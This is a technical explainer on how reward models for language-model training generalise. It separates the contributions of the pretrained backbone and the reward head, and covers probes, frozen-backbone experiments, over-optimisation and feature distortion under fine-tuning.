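# How reward models generalise: the pretrained representation and the reward head

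## What a reward model is made of, and how its two parts can be tested apart

A reward model is a neural network that takes a prompt and a response and returns one number, a score for how good the response is. Chatbot developers train reward models on comparisons. A person or another AI system picks the better of two responses to the same prompt, and training adjusts the network until the picked responses tend to score higher. The scores can then stand in for human judgement when there are too many responses for people to judge, such as when a language model learns from millions of its own responses. The best-known use is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the method that turned raw text predictors into assistants.

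A reward model usually has two parts. The backbone is a language model, already trained on a lot of text, that turns the prompt and response into a list of numbers. The reward head is a small layer on top that turns the list into the score. An 8-billion-parameter Llama model produces a list of 4,096 numbers, so a linear head on it has 4,096 weights, about one for every two million in the backbone.

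Reward models often make errors on text unlike their training data, and either part could be the cause. The backbone may fail to represent what matters, or the head may put the wrong weights on features that the backbone represents well. Knowing which part failed matters because a new head takes very little compute to train, while a new backbone may require a new language model.

### From text to score

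The backbone processes a prompt x and a response y as one sequence of tokens (words or pieces of words) and computes a vector at each position. In most current language models, each vector depends only on the tokens up to that position, so only the last token's vector can reflect the whole response. This vector is the hidden state, or representation, h(x,y).

An ordinary language model multiplies its hidden state by a large matrix, with one row per token in the vocabulary, to predict the next token. To build a reward model, as *The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models* (2026) describes, developers remove that output layer and put a linear projection to a single number in its place. In the notation of Razin, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Why Is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?*, the head is a vector u of the same length as h, and the score is

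r(x,y) = u · h(x,y).

Training needs a rule that connects scores to comparisons. The standard one comes from a 1952 statistical model of paired comparisons by Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry. It sets the probability that response y⁺ beats response y⁻ to σ(r(x,y⁺) − r(x,y⁻)), where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ) squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. The Bradley-Terry loss on a pair is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gives to the actual choice:

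loss = −ln σ(r(x,y⁺) − r(x,y⁻)).

The loss is 0.69 when the two responses score equally, 0.13 when the chosen response scores 2 higher, and 2.13 when it scores 2 lower. Pairs the model ranks wrongly therefore contribute most to further training, while pairs it already ranks correctly by a wide margin contribute almost nothing.

The loss depends only on the difference between two scores. Adding a constant to every score for a given prompt leaves the loss unchanged (Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues, 2023, *Helping or Herding?*), so a raw score means little by itself. For example, the reward model in *Rufus-Air* (2026), an open recipe for training a language model after pretraining, gave the preferred responses in one public dataset an average score of 17.06 and those in another an average of −4.23. These averages do not show that the second dataset has worse responses, because scores for different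 prompts have no common zero point.

### What developers do with the scores

The simplest use of a reward model is best-of-n sampling. A language model, here called the policy, writes n responses to a prompt, the reward model scores them, and the user gets the one with the highest score. Reinforcement learning instead changes the policy's weights so that high-scoring responses become more likely. Developers usually subtract a penalty from the reward for drifting from the starting policy, measured by the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence. This is zero when two policies give every response the same probability and grows as their probabilities differ more. For best-of-n, the divergence is at most ln n − (n−1)/n, which is about 1.8 for n = 16 and 5.9 for n = 1,000.

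Both uses take the reward model away from the data it learned from, because its training comparisons are fixed while the policy's responses keep changing to raise the score. *How Neural Reward Models Learn Features for Policy Optimization* (Higuchi, Kawata et al., 2026) starts its analysis from the exact form of this shift. With a KL penalty of strength β, the best possible policy multiplies the original probability of each response by e^(r/β), where r is the reward model's score, and rescales. If β = 1 and the reward model scores a response 3 points too high, the optimised policy will produce it about 20 times as often, relative to other responses, as it would under a correct score. Scoring a response 3 points too low makes it rarer, which mostly does no visible harm. A small average error on the original distribution therefore doesn't guarantee a good policy, because optimisation shifts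 probability towards responses with large positive errors.

Data that resemble the training data are in-distribution, and data that differ from them in prompts, responses or labelling are out-of-distribution (OOD). Razin and colleagues distinguish two kinds of shift. In token-level shifts, responses keep their meaning but change their wording, as in paraphrases or translations into French and Spanish. In domain shifts, a reward model trained on general chat has to rank answers in mathematics or code. A reward model can perform well under one kind of shift and badly under the other, so a claim that it generalises well is informative only if it specifies the shift.

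Developers no longer get rewards only from scalar heads. They also use programs, where a program can check the answer, and generative reward models, which are language models that write out a verdict, often after some reasoning. *Rufus-Air* uses all three. Programs check mathematics and code, a 32-billion-parameter language model judges the answers of a web-search agent, and a scalar reward model on an 8-billion-parameter backbone scores open-ended quality in the last training stage. That stage raised the policy's win rate on a creative-writing benchmark from 38.6% to 53.0%. The developers excluded prompts with complex constraints from it because the scalar model could not judge them reliably, and they ran it last to limit how long the policy could exploit the scores.

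One reason scalar scoring is still used is that it takes little compute. *Performance Foundations of Parallel & Distributed Reasoning Language Models* (2026) notes that it needs only a single pass through the network per response, with no text to generate. *Small Language Models as Judges for Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) compared a probe (a small trained readout) on a 1.7-billion-parameter model with an 8-billion-parameter generative judge in matched reinforcement-learning runs. The probe used less than a tenth of the judging time and produced the better policy, which scored 0.643 on a science benchmark, compared with 0.594 for the policy trained with the generative judge.

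The other reason is that better ranking does not necessarily make a better reward. In *RRC*, Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2026) trained a scalar and a generative reward model on the same preferences and the same 3-billion-parameter Llama model. The generative one ranked responses much better, but most of its advantage disappeared when its token probabilities were used as scores in reinforcement learning. This was partly because a model that has reasoned to a verdict tends to put nearly all its probability on that verdict. Wang and colleagues recover much of the loss by building the reward from rankings instead, so the weakness comes from one way of extracting scores and may not last. *Fast-Slow Thinking RM* (2026) combines scalar and generative scoring in one system.

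### How to tell that a reward model has failed

The common measure is ranking accuracy, the share of held-out pairs in which the chosen response gets the higher score, with ties counting half. Random guessing scores 50%. *RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin et al., 2025) made the test harder by having the model pick the one right response from four, which lowers the score for random guessing to 25%, and by drawing most of the prompts from unreleased conversations with real users.

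A reward model's benchmark accuracy predicts how well it works in best-of-16 sampling, but hardly predicts how well it works in reinforcement learning. Across 113 reward models, Malik and colleagues found a correlation of 0.87 between benchmark score and best-of-16 results. They then used 17 reward models to train policies with proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a standard reinforcement-learning algorithm. Reward models with benchmark scores from 49.8 to 68.5 produced about equally good policies, provided that the reward model and policy came from the same starting model. When they did not, results dropped sharply, even for reward models near the top of the benchmark. One mismatched pair combined a Llama 3.1 Instruct backbone with a Tulu 3 policy, although both descend from the same Llama 3.1 base model. The backbone evidently affects reinforcement learning in a way that ranking accuracy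 does not measure.

The failure that accuracy misses is over-optimisation: the policy's score under the reward model keeps rising while the quality it stands for stalls or falls. Measuring it takes a second, more trusted judge. People are expensive, so Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, let a 6-billion-parameter "gold" reward model play the part of the human. It labelled 100,000 pairs, smaller "proxy" reward models learned from the labels, and a policy optimised against a proxy while the gold model kept score. With d for the square root of the KL divergence, the gold score under best-of-n followed

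R(d) = d(α − βd),

where α and β are constants fitted for each proxy (this β has nothing to do with the penalty strength above). The curve climbs, peaks at d = α/2β and comes down again. Reinforcement learning gave a similar rise and fall with a logarithm in the second term.

Independent, normally distributed noise cannot explain the fall in the gold score. If the proxy equals the gold score plus such noise, selecting for a high proxy score partly selects for noise. The gold score then rises more slowly than the proxy, by the ratio of the gold score's variance to the proxy's variance, but it still rises. Gao and colleagues conclude that a fall requires either a different kind of noise or some other mechanism. One such mechanism would be systematic errors far from the training data, which a backbone or a head could cause.

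More comparison data improves reward models, but slowly. In *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026) repeated the gold-and-proxy design with current models. They used a 70-billion-parameter gold model and trained proxies with scalar heads on Qwen3 backbones of 0.6 to 4 billion parameters, using between 600 and 300,000 comparisons. The best gold score that any amount of best-of-n selection could reach grew in line with the square root of the logarithm of the number of comparisons. For the smallest proxy, a plain logarithm fits almost as well, but a square root or linear function of the number of comparisons does not. Going from 600 comparisons to 300,000 raises the square root of the logarithm by only 40%. At that rate, a change to the representation or the head that improves generalisation could help as much as a very large number of extra comparisons.

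The gold judge in this design is also a reward model, so the design can't detect errors that gold and proxy share. Tasks with checkable answers avoid this problem. *Calibrated Decision Rewards* (2026) compared the reward with an answer key on all 25,600 responses that a small policy produced during a training run. The reward stayed 0.04 to 0.06 below the true accuracy for all 100 steps, so a changing policy need not lead to over-optimisation, at least in a run of that length.

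### A worked example with two features

A toy case shows how much the representation can matter when everything else stays the same. Suppose the hidden state has only two entries, quality and length, and there is only one training pair. The chosen response is one unit better and one unit longer than the rejected one, so the difference between their hidden states is (1, 1).

If the head starts at u = (0,0) and is trained alone, each step of gradient descent adds a positive multiple of the training difference to u. Both scores are zero at first, so the multiple is half the learning rate, and a learning rate of 2 takes the head to u = (1,1) in one step. Further steps increase the magnitude of u but can't change its direction. The head gives quality and length equal weight because they rose by the same amount in the only example.

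In a test pair, the better response is one unit better and two units shorter, a difference of (1,−2). The score gap is 1·1 + 1·(−2) = −1, so the reward model ranks the pair wrongly and gives the better response a 27% chance of winning.

Next, suppose the representation's quality entry is three times as large, while the responses, label and learning rule stay the same. The training difference becomes (3,1), so the head points along (3,1). The test difference becomes (3,−2), and the gap is 3·3 + 1·(−2) = +7. The ranking is now correct, with a probability above 99.9%. In general, if the representation multiplies quality by c, the gap is c² − 2, so the ranking becomes correct when c exceeds about 1.41.

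Razin and colleagues derive the general version. If the hidden states stay fixed, a small training step on one pair changes the score of any new response by

η · g · h(new) · (h(chosen) − h(rejected)),

where η is the learning rate and g is a positive number that shrinks as the model gets the training pair right. The wording of the new response plays no part except through its hidden state. How a lesson from one pair carries over to another depends on the dot products between hidden states, and the backbone sets those.

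The result does not depend on the backbone alone, because the original representation already contained the information needed to rank the test pair correctly. A head of (9,1) on the unscaled features gives that pair a score gap of 9·1 + 1·(−2) = +7, the same as with the "better" representation. Gradient descent from zero on the one training pair does not arrive at (9,1). The error can reasonably be attributed either to the backbone, because it made quality too small, or to the head's training, because it depends on the scale of the features.

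### Why the split is not absolute

This ambiguity is general. Take any invertible matrix A, replace every hidden state h by Ah, and replace the head u by the inverse transpose of A times u. The two changes cancel:

(A⁻ᵀu) · (Ah) = u · h.

The score of every possible text stays the same. In the example, A triples the first entry, and the head (1, 1) becomes (1/3, 1). The test pair comes out at ⅓·3 + 1·(−2) = −1, as wrong as at the start. So in a finished reward model, there is no definite answer to whether an emphasis on quality is in the backbone or the head, because one can move it between them without changing any score.

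*The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action* (Yao, Li and Liu, 2026) draws a general conclusion for interpretability research: if an architecture allows a rewriting of this sort, any quantity that the rewriting changes is a property of the particular weights, not of the function the model computes. Reward model architectures allow some of these rewritings. Llama, Qwen and similar backbones end by multiplying each entry of the hidden state by a learned constant, and changing those constants rescales the entries as in the example. A statement such as "the head gives length three times the weight of quality" is therefore meaningful only if the scale of both features is fixed.

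Training breaks the symmetry, which is why the example came out differently after tripling. *Can Implicit Bias Explain Generalization?* (2020) notes that gradient descent gives different results after a general linear transformation of the problem, but not after a pure rotation, which, unlike a stretch, preserves dot products. Yao and colleagues observe that the common ℓ2 penalty on large weights also breaks the symmetry, because after a stretch some directions need smaller weights than others and so incur less penalty. The sensible question is therefore whether changing one part and training with everything else the same would have produced a model that ranks new text differently, rather than where something sits in the finished network.

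Training the whole model entangles the two parts in a second way, because the head determines the direction in which the backbone's features move. The score is u · h, so its gradient with respect to the hidden state h is u. Each training step therefore pushes the hidden state of the chosen response along u and that of the rejected response against it. The head usually starts with random weights, so the first step pushes the features in a random direction, which is one cause of feature distortion (damage to pretrained features that are useful outside the training data). A head that started at exactly zero would send the backbone no signal on the first step. After full fine-tuning, the quality of the representation depends partly on the head it was trained with.

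### Six ways to hold something fixed

Experiments get around these problems by changing one part on purpose and keeping as much else as possible the same.

| Intervention | What changes | What stays the same | What it can reveal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Freeze the backbone | Only the head learns | The pretrained hidden states | How far a head gets on features made for predicting text |
| Regularise the backbone | How freely the hidden states may move | Starting model, comparisons | Whether staying close to the pretrained features helps on new text |
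| Replace the backbone | Pretraining run or model family | Comparisons and loss | How much the reward model inherits from pretraining |
| Exchange the readout | Token probabilities take the place of the linear head | Starting model, comparisons, loss | What the route from hidden state to score contributes |
| Edit the head | The head's weights or structure | The hidden states, if the backbone is frozen | Which errors a better head can repair |
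| Probe | A separate classifier learns from the hidden states | The reward model itself | Which information a linear head could use |

Published studies cover these tests to different degrees, mostly with backbones of about 10 billion parameters or fewer. Yang, Ding and colleagues (2024), in *Regularizing Hidden States Enables Learning Generalizable Reward Model for LLMs*, compared frozen, freely fine-tuned and regularised backbones on the same data. Eisenstein and colleagues changed the backbone only slightly. They pretrained five copies of a model from scratch that differed only in the random seed, then fine-tuned each copy five times. Razin and colleagues varied the readout by comparing a linear head with an implicit reward model, whose score comes from the probability that the language model gives the response.

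None of these tests fully separates the two parts. Freezing the backbone fixes the features, but it also cuts the number of adjustable weights from billions to thousands or a few million, so a poor result could mean either poor features or too few adjustable weights. Replacing the backbone also requires a new head, because the entries of one model's hidden state do not correspond to those of another's. Theory can separate the parts more fully than practice. Higuchi and colleagues analyse a two-layer network that first learns its features with the output weights fixed, then fits the output weights with the features fixed, whereas real reward models usually learn both at once.

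Many experiments use LoRA (low-rank adaptation), which is a middle ground between freezing the backbone and training all of it. LoRA keeps a pretrained weight matrix W fixed and adds a learned correction PQ, the product of a tall thin matrix and a short wide one. For a 4,096 by 4,096 matrix W, a correction of rank 16 has 131,072 trainable numbers in place of 16.8 million, or under 1%. The correction normally starts at zero, so the pretrained model is unchanged when training begins. LoRA restricts how the backbone can change, but the hidden states still change during training, so a result with LoRA is not direct evidence about frozen features.

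A linear probe is a linear classifier trained on fixed hidden states to predict a label, such as whether an answer is correct or whether a text is long. A linear reward head trained on a frozen backbone is itself a linear probe, with human preference as the label. If a probe succeeds on held-out examples, the information is present in a form that a linear head could use. The method relies on the idea that networks encode concepts as directions in the hidden state. *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (2026) reports that much research adopts this idea as a working assumption. A successful probe does not show that the reward head uses the information. In the two-feature example, a probe for quality would work perfectly on the unscaled representation, but the reward model built on that representation still ranked the test pair wrongly. A failed probe is also only weak evidence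 that the information is absent, since it may be encoded nonlinearly.

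## Training only the head on a frozen model

The most direct way to find out what pretraining contributes to a reward model is to freeze the backbone and train only the head. If the head then ranks new pairs correctly, the backbone must already have had useful features. Researchers use the term "frozen backbone" both for a language model that nobody has trained on comparisons and for a finished reward model that is getting a new head. Success with a finished reward model is weak evidence about pretraining, because preference training may have produced the features.

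### What a probe reads from an untouched model

Kirin (2026), in *Reading Human Preference from Looped Transformer Internal States*, tested Ouro-2.6B-Thinking, a language model with no reward-model training. The model has 2.6 billion parameters and runs the same 48 layers four times for every token. The test used HH-RLHF, Anthropic's public dataset of conversations in which a person chose between two final replies. Kirin ran each conversation through the frozen model once with each reply and averaged the final hidden states over the last 384 tokens, which gave one vector of 2,048 numbers per reply.

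The linear probe was a logistic regression on the difference between the two vectors, h⁺ − h⁻, with no constant term. This is equivalent to training a linear reward head with the Bradley-Terry loss. After training on 32,000 pairs, the probe picked the preferred reply in 61.5% of 8,000 other pairs. Always picking the longer reply gets 51.8%, and a regression on the replies' lengths and the magnitudes of their vectors gets 52.9%, so the probe uses information beyond length. Some of its errors are unavoidable because HH-RLHF's labels are noisy.

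A small nonlinear network that scored each reply separately, trained on only the 512 directions along which the hidden states vary most, reached 64.9%. A linear probe on the same directions got 62.5%, so about one point of the improvement over a linear probe on the full hidden states came from the narrower input and the rest from the nonlinearity. The hidden states evidently contain some preference information that a standard linear head can't use. A network given both replies at once got 65.6%, but its lead was too small to distinguish from zero, so scoring each reply separately, as reward models do, seems to lose little here.

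Ouro-2.6B-Thinking is a fine-tuned version of a base model, but in an earlier round of measurements the base model's probe scored only one point lower, which was also within the noise. So most of the information the probe uses probably comes from pretraining. The bigger limitation is that the test pairs came from the same dataset as the training pairs, so the result doesn't show how well the probe works on unfamiliar text. The frozen baseline of Yang and colleagues is better evidence for that.

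### Why the first version reported 95%

The first version of Kirin's study, from April 2026, reported 95.2% for a 4.7-million-parameter evaluator network and 84.5% for a linear probe. Kirin withdrew both numbers after adding three controls that any probe on paired responses needs: scoring every pair in both orders, splitting the data by pair, and keeping the end of each conversation.

The evaluator took two replies in order and returned a positive number if it favoured the first. Training randomised the order, but the test always put the preferred reply first. The evaluator had learned to favour whichever reply came first, and did so in both orders for 75.8% of the test pairs. When Kirin reran the test, accuracy was 94.9% with the preferred reply first and 19.2% with it second. Averaging each pair's scores over the two orders gives an accuracy of 64.7%. The original study had checked for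 order effects by swapping the replies in 100 pairs, which moved the scores in opposite directions, with a correlation of −0.94. But adding a constant to every score doesn't change a correlation, so the check missed the constant bias that had inflated the accuracy. An ordinary reward model can't have this particular bias, because it scores each reply separately.

The 84.5% accuracy came from a leak between training and test data. Each pair supplied two rows, the difference h⁺ − h⁻ and its negative, and a random split by row often put one in the training set and the other in the test set. If a linear probe with no constant term gets one row right, it also gets the other right. Splitting by pair lowers the accuracy to 61.5%. A second probe, which labelled single replies, had an accuracy of 21.75% because of the same mistake. Most of its test replies had a partner in the training set with the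 same conversation and the opposite label, so the probe tended to give them the partner's label. The first version had presented this below-chance result as evidence that the model stores preference only as a comparison between replies.

The second version fixed the leak but cut off the end of long conversations, where the two replies differ. This made 615 of the 8,000 test pairs identical, and another 34 were already identical. The probe gave all 649 pairs a difference of exactly zero, which the scoring rule counted as errors, so accuracy was 56.5%. Counting ties as half right raises it to 60.6%.

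### Backbones frozen after preference training

In *Multi-Head ProbeRM*, Wang, Wu and colleagues (2026) measured the gains from training the backbone on preferences separately from the gains from a better head. They used LoRA to fine-tune Qwen3 models of 4 and 8 billion parameters on 95,017 comparisons, then froze them. They trained five linear probes on the frozen models, one each for accuracy, compliance with instructions, clarity, coverage and fidelity to context. The probes read the states of six layers, both at the end of the response and averaged over its tokens. The targets were scores from 1 to 5 that two large language models had given to 18,800 responses. The reward is the mean of the five outputs.

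The table gives mean scores (%) over four benchmarks.

| Backbone | Head and its training | Qwen3-4B | Qwen3-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original Qwen3 | Five probes, AI-written scores | 64.68 | 66.00 |
| Fine-tuned on comparisons | Scalar head, comparisons | 61.25 | 62.46 |
| Fine-tuned on comparisons | One probe, average of the AI-written scores | 65.85 | 66.98 |
| Fine-tuned on comparisons | Five probes, AI-written scores | 66.02 | 68.06 |

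Fine-tuning the backbone improved the five probes by 1.3 and 2.1 points, while replacing the scalar head with the probes improved the fine-tuned models by 4.8 and 5.6 points. Even on the original Qwen3, the probes did about 3.5 points better than the fully trained reward model with its own head. These results suggest that the head was the weak part, but the probes also learned from more informative labels, which scored each of five qualities from 1 to 5 instead of only recording which response won. The ablation can't separate the effect of the labels from the effect of the new head because it has no probe trained on the original comparisons. Using fewer probes or layers makes little difference, since a single probe gets most of the gain and reading only the last layer lowers scores by 0.8 and 0.2 points. The original Qwen3 models are also already assistants, so their features may partly come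 from earlier preference training.

*Probing Preference Representations* (Huo, Wang and colleagues, 2025) compared many more models. Its benchmark, MRMBench, trains separate linear classifiers on a model's final hidden state to predict harmlessness, helpfulness, correctness, coherence, complexity and verbosity. On the benchmark's easier version, Llama 3 8B Instruct averages 71.8%, and FsfairX, a reward model on a Llama 3 8B backbone, averages 76.4%. For Llama 3.1 8B, the instruction-tuned model gets 75.2% and the best reward model gets 79.6%.

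Some of these differences mean little. Five models score exactly 90.9% on complexity, probably because about 91% of the test responses share one label and the classifiers always guess it. Llama 3 scores lower, at 87.6%, which points to a badly fitted classifier rather than missing information. The increases from Llama 3 to FsfairX in correctness (61.8% to 69.8%) and harmlessness (77.1% to 83.2%) are more convincing. Huo and colleagues describe their baselines in one place as preference-trained. If so, the comparison understates what preference training adds.

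### ArmoRM and its 19 labelled heads

FsfairX is also the backbone of ArmoRM, one of the best-known reward models with a frozen backbone. In *Interpretable Preferences via Multi-Objective Reward Modeling and Mixture-of-Experts*, Wang, Xiong and colleagues (2024) took the backbone's weights from an existing Bradley-Terry reward model, which their model card for ArmoRM identifies as FsfairX-LLaMA3-RM-v0.1. The backbone had therefore learned preferences before it was frozen, so ArmoRM's results are not evidence about pretrained features alone.

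To build ArmoRM, Wang, Xiong and colleagues fitted 19 linear heads to ratings from eight datasets, using ordinary regression on a CPU. They then trained a small gating network that uses the prompt's hidden state to weight the heads, so that a coding question can give more weight to the coding heads, for example. The new readout raised the score on the original RewardBench from 83.6 to 89.0 with the same backbone weights. Reasoning rose from 86.4 to 97.3 and the harder chat questions from 65.1 to 76.8, while the easier chat questions fell from 99.4 to 96.9. As with the Qwen3 probes, the new heads had extra labels to learn from. The gain may also not carry over well to other tests. On the four newer benchmarks that Wang, Wu and colleagues used, ArmoRM averaged 60.0%, compared with 64.7% for a single-head Skywork reward model of the same size.

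Some of the 19 heads measure overlapping qualities. The model card lists two heads for helpfulness, two for instruction following and two for complexity, with the heads in each pair coming from different datasets. Wang, Xiong and colleagues also found that most heads correlate strongly with the verbosity head. To correct for this, they subtract a multiple of the verbosity score from each of the other scores, choosing the multiple so that the adjusted score has zero correlation with verbosity on a reference dataset.

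Such correlations can arise even between heads with very different weights. If Σ is the covariance matrix of the hidden states, the covariance between the scores of heads i and j is

uᵢᵀ Σ uⱼ.

Two heads with perpendicular weight vectors still give correlated scores if responses that are high in one direction tend to be high in the other. Σ also depends on the responses, so a correction that removes the link to verbosity on one dataset may leave some of it on another. The five Qwen3 probes overlap too. When Wang, Wu and colleagues used a language model to make 200 responses less clear, the clarity score fell by 0.93 and the compliance score by 0.86.

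### Which layer the head reads and which pairs it learns from

Li, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *Unsupervised Multimodal Reward Modeling*, trained linear heads on frozen Qwen3-VL models, which take images as well as text, without human preference labels. Each training pair consisted of a caption from the web and an altered copy that, for example, changed a red fence to blue.

The head performed best when it read a layer below the last one, four layers down in the 2-billion-parameter model and twelve down in the 8- and 32-billion ones. In the 4-billion model, moving from the last layer to six layers down raised accuracy from 57.5% to 63.3% on the main categories of Multimodal RewardBench. Li and colleagues had used that benchmark to choose the layer, so the gain is probably slightly overstated. On VL-RewardBench, which they had not used to choose the layer, accuracy rose from 65.9% to 68.0%.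 In the fine-tuned Qwen3 text models, the last layer was almost as good as six layers down, perhaps because preference training had already moved the relevant information to the last layer, which the scalar head reads.

With a frozen backbone, the mathematics of the head is simple enough to say exactly what it learns. Write d for the difference h⁺ − h⁻ in a training pair, and add the usual penalty (λ/2)‖u‖² to the Bradley-Terry loss. The loss then has a single minimum, where

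λu = E[σ(−u · d) d].

The head is a weighted average of the training differences, with the most weight on the pairs it still ranks wrongly. Any feature that tends to differ between chosen and rejected responses ends up in the head, even if it has nothing to do with quality. Li and colleagues prove a slightly more general version of this result. They also tried 540 combinations of learning rate, loss temperature and weight decay. All of them ranked at least 99.5% of in-distribution pairs correctly, and choosing among them changed out-of-distribution accuracy by 0.03 points. If a head trained on a frozen model generalises badly, tuning these settings is unlikely to fix it.

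Changing the training pairs helps more. With 15,000 pairs and the 2-billion-parameter model, a head trained on altered captions scored up to 58.4% on the main categories, compared with 54.4% for one trained on pairs from RLAIF-V, a dataset with AI-written preferences. Unfreezing the backbone and training on the RLAIF-V pairs gave 61.3%. At best, the altered captions closed more than half of the gap between the frozen and unfrozen models, although they also supplied over twice as much text as the RLAIF-V pairs.

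The backbone also affects what the head learns from a given set of pairs. One of the clearest examples from the frozen experiments is the safety category of Multimodal RewardBench, where response length largely gives away the answer. After training on the same captions, the head on the 2-billion-parameter model scored 99.8% and the head on the 8-billion-parameter model scored 18.7%. The smaller model's head favoured short responses and the larger one's favoured long ones. Most of the training pairs had equal lengths and so provided almost no information about length, which meant that whether a head favoured short or long responses depended on the backbone's hidden states.

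### Why higher accuracy need not give better selection

Li and colleagues also split the altered captions by how easily CLIP, a model that matches images with text, could detect the change. They trained one head on the easiest quarter and another on the hardest. The two heads learned different rewards, though they scored nearly the same on Multimodal RewardBench, at 59.7% and 60.3%. On VL-RewardBench, one got 72.0% on hallucinations and 63.4% on reasoning, while the other got 78.4% and 56.8%.

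Higher benchmark accuracy did not mean better best-of-16 selection in one test on hard questions, where the policy's most common answer was often wrong. The head on the 2-billion-parameter model beat a majority vote by 10.8 points and the head on the 8-billion-parameter model by 7.2, although the larger model's head is more accurate on VL-RewardBench. Choosing the answer with the highest probability under an untrained model beat the vote by 9.2 points.

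The likely reason is that benchmarks and best-of-n require different comparisons. Benchmark pairs often contrast responses from several models, with errors that annotators picked out. In best-of-n, the head has to tell a single policy's good responses from its bad ones. When Li and colleagues retrained the head on 3,462 such pairs, labelled by automatic checks, the captions it chose mentioned absent objects 5.1 points less often than the policy's default captions did. Its VL-RewardBench accuracy was 61.5%, below the 66.9% and 68.2% of the heads trained on altered captions. The caption result somewhat favours the new head, because the same object check was used in labelling its training pairs and in measuring the result.

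This is consistent with the correlation of 0.87 that Malik and colleagues found between benchmark score and best-of-16 results. Their 113 reward models ranged from poor to very good, whereas these heads are within a few points of one another. A benchmark can separate good reward models from bad ones without helping to choose between two similar heads.

Hidden states can also help identify scores that the policy should not learn from. Huo and colleagues grouped the hidden states of labelled responses into clusters. During reinforcement learning, they discarded responses whose hidden states were far from every cluster. The policy won 62.5% of comparisons with the starting model, up from 57.3% with ordinary PPO. Discarding the same number of responses at random gave 54.3%, so the benefit came from which responses they discarded.

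### Readable information and used information

A successful probe shows only that a linear head could use the information. For the last layer, a simple formula gives how much a particular reward head does use it. Let v be the probe's direction, scaled to length 1. Deleting that direction from the hidden state lowers the reward by

(u · v)(v · h).

If u and v are perpendicular, the deletion changes nothing, however accurate the probe is. The same caution applies to probes on reward models whose hidden states stayed close to the pretrained ones during training.

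The reward head's weights are a poor guide to which blocks of the network affect the score. Nadaf (2026), in *reward-lens*, studied ArmoRM and a Skywork reward model, both with 8 billion parameters. The final hidden state is essentially the sum of what each block adds, so the head's weights split the score into one term per block. Nadaf also replaced each block's output on one response with its output on the other response in the pair, reran the model and measured how the score changed. If the terms showed which blocks matter, they would rank the blocks in a similar order to these changes, but the average rank correlation was −0.26 for Skywork and −0.03 for ArmoRM. The ArmoRM figure is harder to interpret because Nadaf had to average its 19 heads into one direction.

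Interventions can also be hard to interpret. In *Sparse Reward Subsystem in Large Language Models*, Xu, Yuksekgonul and Zou (2026) trained small nonlinear probes to predict whether an ordinary language model would answer a question correctly, then zeroed the 1% of hidden-state entries on which the probe relied most. Accuracy on a mathematics benchmark fell from 75.2% to an average of 20.3% across four layers, while zeroing a random 1% left it at 74.6%. This could mean that the model uses its own estimate of success. But the chosen entries may also have unusually large values, in which case zeroing them could disrupt many computations at once. Xu and colleagues call the evidence preliminary for this reason.

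A probe can also miss information that the model contains. On a third benchmark, Li and colleagues asked the 32-billion-parameter Qwen3-VL model to judge the responses in words. It scored 64.6%, compared with 59.9% for the linear head on the same frozen weights. The model could evidently draw distinctions that the head did not extract from the layer it was attached to.

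## Fine-tuning the whole model and the distortion of its features

Developers usually train the backbone together with the head, since a frozen backbone limits what the head can learn. Training both nearly always helps on text like the training comparisons, but it can hurt on other text, because the backbone may lose or misalign pretrained features that the comparisons don't use.

The theory behind this worry comes from image classification. In *Fine-Tuning can Distort Pretrained Features and Underperform Out-of-Distribution*, Kumar, Raghunathan and colleagues (2022) found that fine-tuning a whole network often gives better results than training only its head when the test images resemble the training images, but worse results when they don't. They explained the pattern with a model small enough to solve mathematically.

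### How the head and the features come apart

The model has two linear layers. A matrix B turns an input x into features Bx, and a head v turns the features into an output v · Bx. Pretraining supplies B, while v starts at random values or at zero. Suppose one training example has the target y, and write e for the error v · Bx − y. A gradient step on the squared error with learning rate η makes these changes:

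change in v = −2ηe · Bx

change in B = −2ηe · v xᵀ.

If an input z is orthogonal to every training input x, its features Bz change by −2ηe · v(x · z), which is zero because x · z = 0. Training therefore leaves the features of z as they were after pretraining, but changes the features of inputs that resemble the training data. The same head is applied to both, and it ends up fitted to the changed features.

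The simplest example has two input variables and one feature. Suppose the right answer is 2x₁ + 2x₂, the pretrained feature is x₁ + x₂, and the training data vary only in x₁. The feature is perfect because a head weight of 2 gives the right answer everywhere. Training only the head finds this weight, since no other weight fits the training data.

Fine-tuning from a head of zero also changes the feature's weight on x₁, b, which starts at 1. With very small steps, v² and b² grow by the same amount, so v² − b² stays at −1. Training stops when vb = 2, which gives v = 1.25 and b = 1.60. The model now computes 2x₁ + 1.25x₂. This fits the training data perfectly, but the coefficient on x₂ is more than a third too low. If the head starts at 3, it ends at 2.91 and the coefficient is too high, and the feature stays unchanged only if the head starts at 2.

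Kumar and colleagues prove a general version of this result for linear networks. The head and the features are tied together throughout training, as v and b are in the example. If the head stays near its starting point, it is wrong for the features that didn't move. If it moves to the right value, the features of the training inputs have to move too, and they no longer suit the head. At every point in training, the model is wrong somewhere, so stopping early does not help. The guaranteed error grows with the distance between the starting head and the right one. A head that starts at zero causes the same problem as a random one.

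The proof assumes that the pretrained features are good and that the test data contain directions missing from the training data. When the pretrained features are poor, the bound becomes vacuous, and fine-tuning may well be better on unfamiliar data too.

The same calculation works for the Bradley-Terry loss. If the backbone were linear, a training step on one pair would change B by

η · σ(−gap) · u (x⁺ − x⁻)ᵀ,

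where gap is the chosen score minus the rejected score. The features would change only along directions in which chosen and rejected responses differ. If no pair in the data set a valid proof against an invalid one, training would leave the features that separate them untouched while changing the head that reads them. A real backbone isn't linear, and all text passes through the same weights, so features of unfamiliar text do move. The theory describes a tendency whose size only experiments can measure.

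### What happened with images

Kumar and colleagues trained classifiers on six image datasets and tested them on ten others whose images differed from the training images. One classifier learned from sketches and was tested on photographs, clip art and paintings. The table gives average accuracy (%).

| Training | Familiar images | Unfamiliar images |
|---|---|---|
| Whole network | 85.1 | 59.3 |
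| Head only | 82.9 | 66.2 |
| Head first, then whole network | 85.7 | 68.9 |

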